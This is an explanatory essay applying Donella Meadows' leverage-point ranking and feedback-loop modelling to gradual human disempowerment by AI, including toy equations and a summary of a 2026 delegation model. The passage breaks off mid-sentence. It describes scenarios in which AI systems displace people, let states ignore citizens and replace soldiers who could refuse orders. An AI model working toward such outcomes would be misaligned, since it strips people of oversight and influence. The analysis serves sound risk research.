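# Choosing where to intervene against gradual human disempowerment by AI: Meadows' leverage points and their rivals

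## Leverage points and gradual disempowerment: the background

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change can greatly alter how the whole system behaves. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist who worked with computer models of economies and ecosystems, ranked twelve kinds of leverage point in a 1999 essay, *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*. She ranked numbers such as tax rates among the weakest and shared assumptions about the world among the strongest.

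Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Much of what they describe is feedback, in which each replacement makes the next one easier and takes away some of people's means of objecting. Anyone who wants to slow this process has to choose where to intervene, and Meadows wrote her ranking of leverage points to guide that kind of choice.

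### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows explained the basic vocabulary with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills or empties, here through the tap and the drain. If 10 litres a minute run in and 8 run out, the water rises by 2 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 9 litres a minute only slows the rise, and the water falls only when less runs in than out. People often overlook this when the stock is less visible than water. For example, a government that halves the rate at which it adds to its debt still has a growing debt.

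A person filling the tub watches the water and closes the tap as the surface nears the right height. This is a balancing loop, in which the gap between the actual and desired height drives a flow that closes the gap. Meadows called this a "negative" loop, but she didn't mean that it was bad. Balancing loops work badly when there is a delay between action and effect. For example, someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded.

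A country's trained translators are also a stock. Graduates add to it, while retirements and career changes reduce it. This stock has a balancing loop too, because when translators are scarce their fees rise, higher fees attract students, and the stock recovers. The loop has a long delay because training takes years, so students who respond to today's fees may graduate into a glut. There is also a reinforcing loop (Meadows' "positive" loop), where a change causes more of the same change. Because translators train new translators, a fall in their number causes some courses to close, so fewer people graduate and the number falls further.

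A loop's gain is the ratio of the change it produces each time round to the change before. In an invented example, the country loses 100 translators, which closes enough courses that it loses another 50, which leads to the loss of 25 more, and so on. The gain is 0.5, and the total loss approaches 200. An initial change *x* in a loop with gain *g* adds up to *x* / (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1. With a gain of 0.8, the same initial loss of 100 grows to 500. With a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the decline continues until another loop stops it or no translators remain. A policy that lowers the gain from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore saves 300 translators, compared with 250 for one that halves the initial loss and leaves the gain at 0.8.

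Other loops can undo a policy. If the government pays for more places on translation courses while translators' fees stay low, many of the extra graduates will leave for better-paid work and the stock of translators will hardly grow. Systems researchers call this policy resistance.

### The twelve levels

Meadows numbered her levels from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest.

| Level | Place to intervene | Example |
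|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers that set how fast flows run, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | A government raises the minimum wage by 5 per cent |
| 11 | Buffers: the size of a stabilising stock compared with its flows | A hospital keeps three months of medicines in store instead of one week |
| 10 | Physical structure: how stocks and flows connect | A country whose railways all meet in the capital builds a line around it |
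| 9 | Delays, compared with the speed at which the system changes | A statistics office publishes job figures every month instead of every year |
| 8 | The strength of balancing loops, compared with what they have to correct | A competition authority hires enough staff to keep up with the mergers that firms propose |
| 7 | The gain of reinforcing loops | A video site stops recommending clips merely because they are already popular |
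| 6 | Information flows: who learns what, and when | A household moves its electricity meter from the cellar to the front hall |
| 5 | Rules: incentives, punishments and constraints | A constitution limits presidents to two terms |
| 4 | The power to add to, change or reorganise the system's own structure | Citizens gain the right to amend the constitution by petition and referendum |
| 3 | The goals of the system | A health service sets out to keep people well, where before it aimed to treat as many patients as possible |
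| 2 | The paradigm: the shared, mostly unstated assumptions from which goals and rules arise | A society stops regarding human beings as a possible form of property |
| 1 | The power to transcend paradigms: to hold any set of assumptions loosely and exchange it for another | People come to treat "growth is good" as one assumption among several, and can drop it |

Taxation shows how one field of policy can span many levels. The rate of income tax is a number (level 12). A law that makes every tax return public changes who knows what (level 6), and a law that decides who owes tax at all is a rule (level 5). The right to write tax law belongs to level 4. The purpose of a tax, such as raising revenue, reducing inequality or discouraging pollution, is a goal (level 3), and such goals rest on a view of what belongs to a person and what belongs to the community (level 2).

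Meadows ranks numbers lowest because changing one usually leaves the system's feedback loops as they were, with the same people pursuing the same aims under the same rules. She ranks goals and paradigms highest because the rest of the system follows from them. She called the order tentative and allowed for exceptions to every item.

Twelve levels are a lot to work with, and Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, sorted them into four groups of three:

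- Parameters (levels 12 to 10): numbers, together with the physical make-up of the system.
- Feedbacks (levels 9 to 7): delays and the two sorts of loop.
- Design (levels 6 to 4): the flow of information, the rules, and the power to change the system's structure.
- Intent (levels 3 to 1): goals, paradigms and the ability to change paradigms.

The first two groups are shallow and the last two are deep. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* gives a simple example from conservation. The share of a country's land under protection is a parameter, a legal right of other species to persist belongs to design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it would be a change of intent. Protecting land is still crucial, but a country's ability to protect more of it depends on the two deeper changes.

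Abson and colleagues generalise this dependence. Intent shapes design, design determines which feedbacks exist and how strong they are, and all three limit which parameters anyone can usefully adjust. Influence can also run the other way. For instance, when people see the effects of climate change more clearly, this change in feedback may shift their values and eventually the system's goals. Abson and colleagues left open how often that happens and whether it is better to act on one level or on several together.

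The more effective places to intervene are also the ones where the system resists change more, according to Dorninger, Abson and colleagues in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, a 2020 review of food and energy research that shares its main title with the earlier article. Their example of a shallow measure is using resources more efficiently. Efficiency is comparatively easy to improve, but people respond to cheaper energy or materials by using more of them (the rebound effect), so efficiency gains alone do not separate economic activity from resource use.

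### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse, such as making new biological weapons, or an AI system abruptly turning on its operators. Kulveit and colleagues describe how disaster could happen without either, and without any person or machine intending it. Firms, ministries and individuals adopt AI because it does some task better or more cheaply, and as a side effect people lose control of the large systems they live in.

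The argument starts from the present, in which economies, states and cultures are, in the paper's term, fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. This alignment is far from perfect, and the authors don't claim that it is just. They point out that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant, and that a large trade in human beings still exists. They are concerned with why these systems are aligned with people at all.

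People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott, go to court and choose what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they need people to run, whether or not anyone is trying to steer them. Kulveit and colleagues call the first kind of influence explicit and the second implicit. They think implicit influence may well be more important, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

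This mutual need is visible in the national accounts. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because a long chain of farmers, hauliers and baristas earn their living by supplying it. The buyers can afford the coffee because they too do paid work.

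States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wants an educated workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse orders. The need for people is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

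Culture, which in the paper covers beliefs, values and practices as well as art, has so far needed humans to spread. Harmful ideas do spread, but an idea that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with it, which has put a rough limit on the damage.

AI could remove the need for people in all three. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI competes with people across nearly all cognitive work, it would also compete for the jobs they might move to. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Human labour also carries payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for machines. Firms that insist on human judgement in every decision would fall behind firms that do not. States face similar pressure from rival states.

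The change can begin before AI is able to do the work. Students who expect AI to do the translating choose another subject, and agencies invest in software. The supply of skilled people then shrinks, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it is a reinforcing loop much like the one involving the closed courses. Wages may be a poor early warning. In a simplified trajectory in the paper, which draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

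Once people are no longer needed, their deliberate acts also lose force. A strike costs an employer little if AI can do the work. Consumers without wages have no spending to withhold, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what voters think. Machines that will fire on a crowd when ordered replace police and soldiers who might have refused, and good enough surveillance could let the authorities stop a protest before it forms. AI may also make existing faults worse. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

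Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the three systems can spread harm as easily as correct it. A state can regulate an economy that has stopped serving people, but companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live as well as they do now or better. If the process goes far enough, disempowerment becomes absolute, and people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

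In the economy, the relative case is one where labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people still receive money from investments, government transfers or a universal basic income. GDP grows fast, but more and more of the growth serves purposes unrelated to people, such as ever larger computing facilities, and people have little say in this. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment may be abundant and nearly free while food and housing become unaffordable, and the supply chains people need to survive decay because they are no longer profitable.

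In a relatively disempowered state, elections continue and public services may even improve. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean, and citizens find it hard to follow or contest the result. In an absolutely disempowered state, the government works to preserve itself and treats human participation as a source of error or a security risk. People cannot understand its laws without a machine.

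In its discussion of culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would produce culture mainly for one another. An ideology hostile to humans could then outlive the people it harmed, since it would no longer need them to pass it on.

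The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A generous transfer payment could keep people out of absolute poverty but do nothing about their loss of influence. It could even deepen that loss if it left everyone dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. In the authors' view, relative disempowerment would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because even if living standards held up, people could no longer direct the economy's resources to purposes of their own choosing. The authors think disempowerment that became global and permanent could plausibly end in human extinction.

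### The question that joins the two

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is easy to put in Meadows' terms, although they do not use her ranking. Human influence behaves like a stock that many small losses can drain. Economies and states depend on people, which creates balancing loops. For example, a government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue and has to change course. AI weakens those loops, and competition to adopt it drives reinforcing ones.

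One could try to interrupt the process at any depth. A tax on automation and a payment to displaced workers are parameters. Limits on how fast companies can turn profits into political influence would lower the gain of a reinforcing loop. A duty to publish which public decisions AI systems make, or a rule that reserves some of those decisions for people, would change the design. A government that stopped measuring its success by GDP growth would change its intent. The paper lists many possible remedies, some of them close to these, but says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

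Meadows' order favours deep changes, like changes to rules and goals, for interrupting loops of this sort. But these usually take time and broad agreement, and people need influence to make them. Influence is the stock that is draining, so a remedy that would work if a society adopted it today may no longer be possible by the time enough people want it.

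## How far the ranking can be trusted

Meadows' list drew on decades of modelling by many analysts, but nobody had calculated the order. She wrote the first version at a meeting about the new rules of world trade, including the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization. She thought the negotiators were inventing a huge system without knowing how it would behave, and that the controls under discussion were far too weak for it. She got up and wrote nine places to intervene on a flip chart.

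### From nine items to twelve

Meadows published the nine items in the magazine *Whole Earth* as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), and added a tenth at the end, numbered zero. Her 1999 essay lists twelve. In it she admitted that the flip-chart list was "not exactly tightly reasoned", and said she had added items and changed the order because of comments from systems analysts and activists.

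| 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|
| 9. Numbers, including delays | 12. Numbers; 9. Delays |
| 8. Material stocks and flows, including buffers | 11. Buffers; 10. Physical structure |
| 7. Balancing loops | 8. Balancing loops |
| 6. Reinforcing loops | 7. Reinforcing loops |
| 5. Information flows | 6. Information flows |
| 4. Rules | 5. Rules |
| 3. Self-organisation | 4. Power to change the system's structure |
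| 2. Goals | 3. Goals |
| 1. Paradigm | 2. Paradigm |
| 0. Power to transcend paradigms | 1. Power to transcend paradigms |

Delays moved the most between Meadows' 1997 and 1999 rankings. In 1997 she treated them as a kind of number, at the bottom of the list, and in 1999 she placed them above physical structure. She also separated buffers from the rest of the physical structure and ranked them below it, although in 1997 she had described buffers as the part of that structure most likely to give leverage.

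The two essays also differ on what was on the flip chart. In 1999 Meadows recalled material flows in sixth place, above both kinds of feedback loop, and power over the rules in third. In the 1997 version, material stocks and flows are eighth and self-organisation is third.

The ends of the list stayed the same throughout, with numbers at the bottom and goals and paradigms at the top. The middle is less settled, and Meadows called the order "slithery". It would be unwise to choose a proposal at level 8 over one at level 10 because of their ranking.

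The 1997 essay supports the ranking mostly with examples. For information flows, Meadows describes a development of identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Households that could see the meter used 30 per cent less electricity. She introduces this with "the story goes" and gives no source. Her other main example, a public register of toxic emissions, is much better documented. Such cases show that a change at level 6 can have a large effect, but Meadows doesn't compare it with what a tax or a new rule would have done in the same place.

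### What researchers have tested

Most later research uses the list to sort interventions. Dorninger and colleagues sorted those in 301 empirical studies, 129 about food systems and 172 about energy, which they selected from 1,906 search results. Each study had to describe an intervention meant to make a system more sustainable, either one already carried out or one the researchers proposed based on their findings. The reviewers assigned each intervention to one or more of the four groups of levels. Parameters accounted for 41 per cent of the assignments, feedbacks 17 per cent, design 37 per cent and intent 5 per cent.

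These figures measure how often researchers study each kind of intervention, not how well it works. Failed interventions and untried proposals count as much as successful ones. Academics' habits also account for much of the share for design. The largest part of that share was producing new knowledge, which the reviewers classed under information flows, and they suspect that scientists naturally tend to recommend more science. Engineers mostly studied parameters, while researchers with a social or political approach paid more attention to design and intent. Dorninger and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect the deep levels. They may be right, but a paradigm is also much harder to study empirically than a fuel tax, and that alone could produce a low figure for those levels.

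One of the review's results fits the ranking poorly. Interventions whose outcome was lower emissions, more efficient technology or new income were mostly at the level of parameters, while more than half of those whose outcome was a shift in norms targeted intent. The review mixes observed outcomes with hoped-for ones, so this can't settle which level has the larger effect. But the purpose of a climate policy is to lower emissions, and a change in norms may not do that. The reviewers point out that environmental awareness often fails to lead to action.

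In *The Public Health 12 framework*, an Australian team tried to turn the list into a working tool by rewording all twelve levels for health workers and matching them to actions from three community obesity-prevention programmes in Victoria. They found no real example of level 1 and had to imagine one. For level 2, a shift in a population's fundamental beliefs, they chose a regional project to improve the taste of tap water. Another team could easily have filed that project under physical structure, eight levels lower. Two of the three programmes ran as randomised trials, but the trials tested whole packages of actions, so they cannot show which level made the difference.

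Other health studies have the same limitation. *Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care* used Meadows' levels to classify the support that health plans gave to clinics in Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. It found barriers and unintended consequences at both shallow and deep levels, which gives no reason to think that deep measures are more dependable. *'It's about collaboration'*, by a team promoting physical activity in the English county of Suffolk, notes that public health still has no gold standard for identifying leverage points. The team used network statistics to find well-connected factors on its map of the system, but only as a rough guide, because such statistics can lead to false conclusions.

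Computer simulation would be a natural way to test the order, since a modeller can change one element of a system at a time and compare the results. But *Places to intervene in a model* reports that the levels remain "largely absent" from the modelling literature. The study uses them to classify the changes people make to a model while building it, and finds that early changes tend to be deep and later ones shallow. This is useful to modellers, but it doesn't show which changes to a society would have the most effect.

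*Systems map / Leverage points*, an anonymous online guide from Product on Purpose, mentions only one direct attempt to validate the ranking, a 2014 study by Vodonick of three cohousing communities over two years. The study was small and qualitative, and it included no controlled test of whether a higher level predicts a larger effect. No study appears to have compared effect sizes across the levels, in public health or any other field.

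The ranking is therefore an untested hypothesis, and some of its leading users describe it as one. Fischer, Abson and colleagues (2022) write in *Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* that deeper levels are "hypothesised" to have more influence.

### Objections and replies

The ranking is hard to test because its defenders can explain away results that seem to contradict it. If a government raises a tax and an industry changes radically, a defender can reply that the tax must have altered the industry's goals, so the real intervention took place at level 3. If a campaign to change attitudes fails, the defender can say that it never reached the paradigm. This reasoning makes deep changes powerful by definition, so no evidence could show otherwise.

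Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by classifying each intervention by what people changed, before anyone knows the result. A change in a tax rate then stays at level 12 whatever its effects. This would make the ranking testable if different people classified the same intervention the same way, but the tap water project suggests that they may not. Fischer and colleagues, who sorted findings from farming regions in Australia, Romania and Ethiopia into the four groups, acknowledge that some of their decisions were subjective.

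The best argument for the ranking comes from Abson and colleagues, who argue that deep features of a system limit what shallow measures can do. The European Union has added environmental measures to its farm policy, and critics find that these do too little to halt the loss of biodiversity. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the policy, which favours large-scale industrial farming and rests on the belief that agriculture should maximise output. This is a plausible explanation of why changing a parameter had little effect, but it does not follow that a campaign against the belief would have protected more biodiversity for the same effort.

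Meadows ranked places to intervene partly by how much a change would achieve and partly by how hard it is to make, but she treated difficulty inconsistently, which is a problem for the whole list. In the 1997 essay she wrote that the length of delays would be a high leverage point if delays were not so hard to change. She ranked buffers lower for the same reason. She considered the objection that paradigms should come last because they are harder to change than anything else. She rejected it because a paradigm is not physical or expensive to change, and a single person can change their mind in a millisecond. But she conceded that societies resist such changes more than any others.

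Later uses of the ranking also mix power with difficulty. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural American veterans' access to primary care, ranks the levels by both their capacity to bring about change and the difficulty of doing so. Changing how far a veteran must live from a clinic to qualify for outside care is near the bottom, and replacing the American system with a single public insurer is near the top. Because the single insurer ranks as both more powerful and harder to achieve, a campaigner cannot use the ranking to decide which of the two to work for.

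That choice depends on the effect of a change multiplied by the probability that a given effort will bring it about. In an invented case, a year's campaigning gives a tax change worth 5 units of benefit a 60 per cent chance of passing, so the expected benefit is 3 units. If the same year's work gives a change of national goals worth 40 units a 5 per cent chance, the expected benefit is 2. At a 10 per cent chance it would be 4, and the change of goals would be the better choice. The ranking may well be right about which change has the larger effect, but it doesn't help estimate whether the chance is 5 or 10 per cent, which decides the choice here.

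Critics also object that the list neglects power. In *A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools*, Laven, Mazé and Wallace report the view of Chan and colleagues (2020) that Meadows' framework fits badly where individuals and groups have competing purposes that change over time. Unlike a thermostat, a society has no single goal that someone can reset, so "change the goals of the system" leaves open whose goals should give way to whose.

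Meadows told her readers to look at who controls the rules if they wanted to understand a system's worst faults, and she complained that corporations had designed the trade system for their own benefit. But she treated power mainly as something found at particular levels, although it affects the chance of success at all of them. For example, a ministry can change a tax rate on its own authority, while citizens who want to change the constitution need far more support and may face opponents with more to lose.

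Another problem is that an intervention's level depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A company's goal is a deep feature of the company but only one of many thousands of small parts in the national economy. Numbers and goals can also be hard to tell apart. A central bank's 2 per cent inflation target is a number that officials could change in an afternoon, and it is also the goal that the bank's other decisions serve. Meadows acknowledged this difficulty in 1997, writing that system goals are themselves parameters that can make a big difference. She therefore counted only the goals of whole systems as strong leverage points. This helps once people agree which system they mean, so anyone who assigns a level should first name the system.

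The word "leverage" may be misleading. *Stop Using Leverage Points*, a newsletter essay by a practitioner of systems change, describes a development agency that commissioned maps of feedback loops in an African country. The researchers identified the most influential variables on the maps. To plan its projects, the agency then took each variable off the map and drew a straight chain of causes and effects from it, leaving out the loops that could have cancelled the effect. A list of levers encourages this misuse, even though Meadows warned against it at the end of her essay, where she recommended disciplined thinking over pushing levers.

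### Two parameters with large effects

The claim that numbers are weak is the easiest part of the ranking to check, because governments change numbers often. In the 1997 essay, Meadows guessed that about 95 per cent of attention goes to numbers, and thought that changing them rarely changes a system's behaviour. She wrote that limits on campaign donations had not cleaned up politics and that central banks had not ended the business cycle by adjusting interest rates. In 1999 she added the example of Los Angeles, where decades of the world's strictest air pollution standards had reduced pollution but had not made the air clean.

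In *Association of Improved Air Quality with Lung Development in Children* (2015), Gauderman and colleagues examined how much those standards helped children. They compared three groups of children who grew up in the same five Southern California communities between 1994 and 2011, while levels of fine particles and nitrogen dioxide were falling. The share with clinically poor lung function at age 15 fell from 7.9 per cent in the earliest group to 3.6 per cent in the latest. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the improvement in lung growth tracked the fall in pollution most closely.

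Meadows' description of Los Angeles remained accurate after this. The region still breaches the federal ozone standard, and most people there still travel by car. The standards did little to change how the system works, but they probably greatly reduced the number of teenagers with damaged lungs. Much of the disagreement about parameters arises because some people judge them by the first kind of effect and others by the second.

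Deeper levels did matter in this case. Federal law allows California to set stricter limits for vehicles than the rest of the country, and a state agency has the authority to keep tightening them. Without these rules, the numerical limits could not have moved so far, but the agency still had to change them repeatedly.

Tobacco tax is an even purer example of level 12. The World Health Organization estimates that a tax rise that increases tobacco prices by 10 per cent reduces consumption by about 4 per cent in rich countries and about 5 per cent in poorer ones. Governments can repeat the rise. Jha and Peto, in *Global Effects of Smoking, of Quitting, and of Taxing Tobacco* (2014), report that France tripled the inflation-adjusted price of cigarettes between 1990 and 2005, while consumption per adult fell by half.

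The tax probably did not do this alone. By a rough calculation, tripling the price would reduce consumption by about 36 per cent if smokers' sensitivity to price stayed constant as it rose. France also changed the rules in 1991, with a law that banned tobacco advertising and restricted smoking in public places. A defender of the ranking could add that voters only accept such taxes once they have come to see smoking as a public harm. That may be true, but the tax is still a very effective number for a finance minister to change once the votes are there.

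Meadows wrote that parameters become leverage points only when they enter a range where they set off something higher on the list. Interest rates and birth rates can do this because they control the gain of reinforcing loops. In a computer model of the world economy that she had worked with, raising the growth rate of capital had an unremarkable effect up to a point. Then a tiny further increase turned steady growth into oscillation, and more increases led to chaos. Getting there took an absurd growth rate, equivalent to the economy doubling within a year.

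The range matters because the same step in gain has a much larger effect when the gain is already close to 1. Raising the gain from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the total change from 2 to about 2.2 times the initial change, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20 times. Meadows thought such critical numbers were rarer than people believe, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of sensitive ranges.

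This exception doesn't cover Los Angeles or tobacco. Pollution fell gradually as the limits tightened, and smoking responds to price at ordinary levels of tax, without any sign of a threshold. Both parameters worked because governments changed them by a large amount and kept changing them. "Numbers are weak" is better read as a warning about small adjustments that other loops can cancel. Nobody appears to have measured the gain of the loops that drive AI adoption, so we don't know whether they are near a critical range.

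### Using the list as a checklist

Meadows offered the 1997 list as "an invitation to think more broadly about system change", and it serves that purpose well. Suppose a group worried about gradual disempowerment has collected ten proposals, all of them taxes or payments. By going through the levels, the group would see that it had not considered who gets to see how AI systems make public decisions, or who may change the rules for using those systems. The Australian health researchers recommend their version for much the same purpose, to find levels at which nobody has planned any action.

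The group would then have to estimate separately what each option could achieve, how likely it is to be adopted and how long it would take. It would also have to check that each option pushes in the right direction, since even a strong lever can do harm when pushed the wrong way, as Meadows' teacher Jay Forrester concluded about subsidised city housing. A proposal's level can suggest what to ask. For a tax, the group might ask which feedback loops will counteract it, and for a new national goal, who has the power to adopt it and why they would want to. The group would have to answer these questions with evidence about the particular tax or goal, because its place on the list doesn't measure its effect.

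## Drawing the loops and finding the ones that matter

A group has to draw the feedback loops before it can say which ones will counteract a tax or a rule. A first diagram takes an afternoon, but working out which loops matter takes much longer because it depends on how strong and how fast each link is.

### From a list to a diagram

The group starts by choosing a stock. Human influence over one named decision is easier to handle than human influence over society as a whole, which is so vague that nobody could say whether it rose or fell last year. For example, in a hypothetical welfare office where an AI system recommends whether to grant disability benefits, the stock could be the number of caseworkers who can judge a claim soundly without seeing the recommendation. The office could measure this by hiding the recommendation on a sample of claims and comparing the caseworkers' decisions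 with an expert panel's.

Next, the group lists what changes the stock. Training raises it, and retirements lower it. Lack of practice also lowers it if caseworkers mostly approve whatever the system recommends.

Each influence becomes an arrow with a sign. A plus means the two things move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. A plus doesn't mean the effect is good. If delegating more claims to the system leads to more wrongful refusals, that arrow has a plus.

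The group then follows the arrows until they return to where they began. When the office delegates more claims, caseworkers get less practice (minus). With less practice, fewer of them can judge a claim alone (plus). With fewer capable caseworkers, the manager delegates more (minus). The two minus signs cancel out, so this loop is reinforcing, as is any loop with an even number of minus signs. A loop with an odd number is balancing. The office also has a balancing loop, in which more delegation causes more wrongful refusals (plus), these lead to more successful appeals (plus), and the appeals make the office delegate less (minus).

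The group should also mark delays. An appeal might take two years to reach a court, while caseworkers could lose their skills in months. By the time the court orders human review of the claims, the office may have few people left who can do it.

An analyst can easily stop before closing the loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes gradual loss of control as a sequence: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This helps show where safeguards could go, and Chin concludes that most must come late in the sequence because people want capable AI. But the sequence runs only one way, although Chin classes the risk as non-linear. For instance, it omits that people without wages may also lose political influence, which would make it easier to replace the next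 group of workers.

Finally, the group records the evidence for each link. Three grades are enough:

- Observed: someone has documented the link in the setting that the diagram describes.
- Plausible: someone has documented it elsewhere, or with an older technology.
- Conjectured: the link rests on argument alone.

In the welfare office, the link from delegation to lost skill would be plausible. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who worked with AI for 12 weeks. When they worked without it afterwards, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21 per cent lower than before. The link from lost skill to more delegation would remain a conjecture until someone checked how the manager decides.

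### Links between the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe six one-way links between the three systems, each of which can spread harm as well as correct it. Suppose the stock in each system is its misalignment, or how far it fails to produce what people want. All six arrows are then marked with a plus, meaning that a rise in one system's misalignment raises misalignment in the others, and a fall lowers it.

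The links need two grades each, because a link may be well documented in its ordinary form while AI's effect on it is uncertain.

| Link | How it works | Ordinary form | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Companies lobby and donate to campaigns | Observed: the tobacco industry influenced policy for decades | Plausible: AI companies have a similar motive to resist regulation |
| Economy to culture | Companies advertise and buy media outlets | Observed: the tobacco industry also influenced public attitudes | Plausible: companies that invest heavily in AI own most of the largest social media sites |
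| State to economy | Governments set taxes, property rights and the rules for contracts | Observed: states have seized their citizens' property | Conjectured: governments rewrite these rules in favour of automated firms |
| State to culture | Governments restrict speech, set curricula and fund the arts | Observed: states have used control of information to justify harming citizens | Plausible: some Chinese AI models refuse politically sensitive questions |
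| Culture to state | Beliefs shape votes and political movements | Observed: prejudice has sustained discriminatory laws | Conjectured: narratives produced by AI turn voters against their own interests |
| Culture to economy | Values shape what people buy and where they work | Observed: prejudice has also sustained economic discrimination | Conjectured: as AI companions become acceptable, spending moves from people to machines |

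*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites reports and public tests for the example of the Chinese models. These show that the models refuse, which fits China's content rules, but not how the refusals affect people's beliefs. Most of the other evidence is historical. It shows that harm can travel along all six links, but not how much AI adds to any of them.

A remedy can also create new links. Transfer payments can make people dependent on the state, and a state that regulates AI-generated culture gains control over what citizens see. Giving citizens more direct power over the state may make it more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another. A group should therefore add each proposed remedy to the diagram and look for loops again.

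### What happens when a link is removed

An illustrative calculation shows why the arrangement of the links matters. Suppose that each system's misalignment corrects itself at a rate of 0.3 a year, and that each of the other two systems raises it by 0.2 times their own misalignment. For the economy (*E*), the state (*S*) and culture (*C*), the first equation is:

d*E*/d*t* = 0.2(*S* + *C*) − 0.3*E*

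The other two have the same form. If all three systems are equally misaligned, each receives 0.2 from each of its two neighbours and corrects 0.3, so misalignment grows at 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.1 a year. It doubles in about seven years, although each system would recover on its own.

| Links removed | Loops left | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Economy to state | 3 | 1.618 | 0.024 |
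| Economy to state, and state to economy | 2 | 1.414 | −0.017 |
| Economy to state, and culture to state | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |

The factor is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, which has a 1 for each link that exists and a 0 for each that doesn't. Whatever levels the three systems start from, they settle into fixed proportions, where each system's inputs add up to the factor times its own level. Without the link from economy to state, for example, the economy and culture end up 1.618 times as misaligned as the state. The state's only input is culture, at 1.618 times the state's own level. The economy's inputs are the state and culture, which add up to 1 + 1.618 = 2.618 times the state's level, or 1.618 times the economy's own level.

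Removing a single link slows the growth in misalignment but doesn't stop it. Removing both links between the economy and the state makes misalignment decline slowly, halving in about 40 years. Removing both links into the state halves it in about seven years. The first change leaves culture in one loop with the economy and another with the state, whereas the second takes the state out of every loop, because neither of the other systems can influence it. In practice, nobody could or should insulate a state completely from culture, since public opinion reaches the state by the same route. But the comparison suggests looking for the system that takes part in most of the loops, as well as for the worst single link.

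The comparison holds whenever the links are equally strong, but whether misalignment grows depends on how strong they are. At a link strength of 0.14 instead of 0.2, misalignment would decline with all six links in place. Nobody has measured these strengths, so we can't tell from this example whether real misalignment would grow.

### Two formal models

Two papers from 2026 put loops of this kind into equations. Park and colleagues follow human capability (*H*) and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (*D*), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

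d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate. Learning is slow for people who know almost nothing, but ε, set at 0.01, keeps it from stopping. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability (*K*) exceeds their own, at a speed set by γ, and δ adds pressure from others who already delegate. This is the same reinforcing loop as in the welfare office.

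When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable end states. Depending on where they start, people either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or lose all capability and delegate everything. Once *K* reaches 1, the state with full capability is no longer stable.

The paper's headline threshold is lower, at about 0.85. It comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation, in which average capability ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, by the authors' conversion of benchmark scores. The authors attribute the lower threshold to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early. Their starting values probably matter too, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so AI overtakes them just below the threshold. When the authors start the equations at 0.95 with almost no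 delegation, capability stays near 1 for every *K* below 1. They also assumed values for the strength of social pressure (0.5) and the share of tasks AI can do (0.7).

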